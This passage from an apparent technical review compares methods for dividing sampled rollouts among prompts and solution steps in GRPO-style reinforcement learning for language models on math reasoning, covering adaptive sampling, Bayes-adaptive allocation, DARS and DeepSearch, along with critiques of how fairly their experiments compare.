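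Adaptive sampling helped more when the training prompts were harder. Xiong and colleagues repeated the experiment using only prompts that the original model had solved once or twice in 16 tries. For the small model, the gain over GRPO rose from 2.3 to 3.6 points. But both methods produced less accurate models than with the ordinary training set, at 45.5% for adaptive sampling and 41.9% for GRPO. It may therefore be better to keep prompts of medium difficulty in the training set than to rely on extra rollouts to make hard ones useful.

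### Choosing each rollout after seeing the last

An allocation can also change as the results of the current batch come in. Moradi Kalarde, Toroghi and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training*, treat allocation as a sequential decision problem. The state is the number of right and wrong responses to each question so far, and each decision picks the question that gets the next rollout. With a uniform prior, a question with s right responses out of n has an estimated pass rate of (s + 1)/(n + 2).

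The method works backward from the end of the budget. It first assigns a value to every possible final set of results, then gives each earlier state the value

V(state) = max over j of [ p̂ⱼ · V(one more right for j) + (1 − p̂ⱼ) · V(one more wrong for j) ]

where p̂ⱼ is the estimated pass rate of question j. The best choice of j in each state goes into a table before training starts, so an allocation decision during training only requires looking it up.

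Someone still has to define a good final set of results. Moradi Kalarde and colleagues tried six definitions, including the number of questions with at least one right response and the total reward variance. They preferred to score a batch by the lowest reward variance of any question in it, which did best in 5 of 14 combinations of model and dataset, more than any other definition. A saturated question has zero variance, which makes the whole batch's score zero, so the method keeps sampling such questions. In one batch, questions with only right responses up to that point got many more rollouts than average.

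With an average of eight rollouts per question, the method raised accuracy in all 14 combinations, by a mean of 4.2 points over GRPO and 3.2 over Dr. GRPO. The models had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and the tasks covered mathematics, logic and common sense. The mean gain over DAPO was 3.6 points, but the experiments appear to use only DAPO's loss function, not its dynamic sampling. The largest gains were on common sense, where the reported accuracies suggest a test set of only about 170 questions.

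The exact method is hard to scale. In the reported setting for the 8-billion-parameter model, each table covers 4 questions and 16 rollouts, which gives about 735,000 possible states. With dozens of questions, there are far too many states for any computer to handle. One of the paper's plots shows a batch of at least 28 questions for that model, which doesn't match the reported setting. The comparison used equal numbers of rollouts, but running times may have differed because each decision has to wait for earlier responses to finish.

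VIP gives the fewest rollouts to prompts with pass rates near 0% or 100%, while this method often gives them the most. Both beat an equal split in most comparisons, so such a gain is weak evidence that a particular rule is right. Only a direct comparison of the two could show which is better.

### More prompts or more rollouts per prompt

In *Depth-Breadth Synergy in RLVR*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared using more rollouts per prompt (depth) with using more prompts per batch (breadth). Their baseline used Dr. GRPO with 128 prompts per batch and 8 rollouts per prompt. One variant raised the rollouts per prompt to 32, and another raised the number of prompts to 3,072. A third method, DARS, kept 128 prompts but gave hard ones more rollouts.

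DARS first samples a small group for each prompt to estimate its pass rate, p, then adds rollouts up to a total of 32 per prompt. The version in the table aims for a total proportional to 1/p. If the first group has 8 responses, a prompt with four right gets no more, one with two right gets 8 more, and one with one or none right gets 24 more, which reaches the limit. Yang and colleagues prove that, without the limit and with known pass rates, this allocation is equivalent to maximising the average of log p, the same objective that Xiong and colleagues use.

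In the table, the total number of rollouts is the batch size times the rollouts per prompt times the planned number of training steps. "One try" is average accuracy over five sets of mathematics problems, and "128 tries" is the share of problems the model solved at least once in 128 attempts.

| Model and method | Total rollouts | One try | 128 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, baseline | 0.61 million | 49.6% | 79.6% |
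| 1.5B, 32 rollouts per prompt | 2.46 million | 50.1% | 79.9% |
| 1.5B, 3,072 prompts | 2.58 million | 51.5% | 79.2% |
| 1.5B, DARS | 1.84 million | 50.0% | 82.1% |
| 1.5B, DARS with 3,072 prompts | – | 52.4% | 82.2% |
| 7B, baseline | 0.51 million | 55.3% | 81.4% |
| 7B, 32 rollouts per prompt | 2.05 million | 57.0% | 80.3% |
| 7B, 3,072 prompts | 1.84 million | 57.7% | 79.2% |
| 7B, DARS | 1.29 million | 57.3% | 83.5% |
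| 7B, DARS with 3,072 prompts | – | 58.4% | 83.4% |

Yang and colleagues report that more prompts raised single-try accuracy by 1.9 to 3.7 points. Averaged over all five sets, accuracy rose by 1.9 points for the smaller model, 2.4 for the larger one, and 3.2 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. But these runs used about four times as many rollouts as the Qwen baselines.

The fairer comparison is with 32 rollouts per prompt, because the totals are within about 10% of each other. Compared with that variant, using more prompts raised single-try accuracy by 1.4 and 0.7 points on the two Qwen models and by 0.1 on the Llama model. These gains are much smaller than those over the baseline.

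Even this comparison changes more than breadth. The runs with 3,072 prompts used a learning rate five times as high and far fewer training steps (105 instead of 600 for the smaller model). Yang and colleagues suggest that larger batches help by reducing noise in the update and keeping the model's word choices varied for longer. The experiment can't separate these effects from the change in learning rate.

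Extra rollouts on hard prompts mainly improved the results with 128 tries. These results can change separately from single-try accuracy. If a problem's single-try pass rate rises from 1% to 3%, the chance of solving it at least once in 128 tries rises from 72% to 98%. Raising another problem's pass rate from 50% to 60% adds more to single-try accuracy but barely changes the chance of solving it at least once in 128 tries, which was already almost 100%.

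Compared with giving every prompt 32 rollouts, DARS reached this result with 25% fewer rollouts on the smaller model and 37% fewer on the larger one, but the time per training step fell by only 11% and 14%. The number of rollouts is an imperfect measure of the savings because updating the model also takes time and hard problems may need longer responses. None of the gains reported for VIP, Reinforce-Ada or DARS come from comparisons at equal token counts.

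The choice of checkpoint may also have helped DARS. For the other methods, Yang and colleagues reported the checkpoint with the best single-try accuracy. For DARS, they reported the one with the best 128-try result among those that beat the baseline's single-try accuracy. The 128-try result peaks early in training and then falls, so this choice favours DARS on that measure. But they also report that DARS's highest 128-try result at any point in training was above those of the runs with 8 or 32 rollouts per prompt.

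DARS measures each prompt's difficulty again at every step. When difficulty was measured only once, before training, the two Qwen models scored 80.4% and 81.1% with 128 tries, compared with 82.1% and 83.5% under DARS. With fixed estimates, prompts that the model has since learned to solve keep receiving rollouts.

### Dividing rollouts among steps

A continuation takes fewer tokens than a full response because part of the solution is already written. Suppose a solution has ten steps of equal length, and we sample eight continuations after each of the first nine. These 72 continuations use as many tokens as 36 full responses, which would be enough for eight responses to each of four more prompts, with four responses left over. Counting each continuation as a full rollout would therefore overstate the number of tokens needed to study steps.

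*DeepSearch* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) uses a tree search during training instead of sampling a fixed number of continuations from every step. The policy generates several next steps from a partial solution and extends them until they reach an answer or a length limit. A checker grades the answers. A right answer adds to the value of every step that led to it, with later steps getting more credit. In a ten-step solution, the second step gets 0.2 and the last gets 1.

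The search then compares all the unfinished partial solutions in the tree and extends the one with the highest

λ₁ · tanh(value of the previous step) + λ₂ · uncertainty + λ₃ · √(depth / maximum depth)

where tanh limits the first term to between −1 and 1, uncertainty is the entropy of the policy's word choices, and the constants λ set the weight of each term. The last term favours partial solutions that are nearly complete, which are also the cheapest to finish. The value term directs the search toward steps that have led to right answers before. If every answer is wrong, the search instead selects the wrong solution in which the policy was most confident and uses it for training.

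Searching every problem would take too much compute, so Wu and colleagues search only the problems on which four ordinary attempts all fail (a success rate below 25%). This filter is rough, since a problem with a 10% pass rate qualifies 66% of the time and one with a 50% pass rate qualifies 6% of the time. When the search solves a problem that remains hard for the policy, the program stores the solution and later combines it with ordinary rollouts instead of searching again.

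The resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 62.95% on mathematics tests. Wu and colleagues report that training it took 5.7 times fewer processor-hours than training for longer with ordinary rollouts. Processor-hours are a better comparison here than rollout counts because the continuations differ in length. But DeepSearch also filters the problems and reuses stored solutions, so this figure doesn't show how much of the saving came from dividing rollouts among steps.
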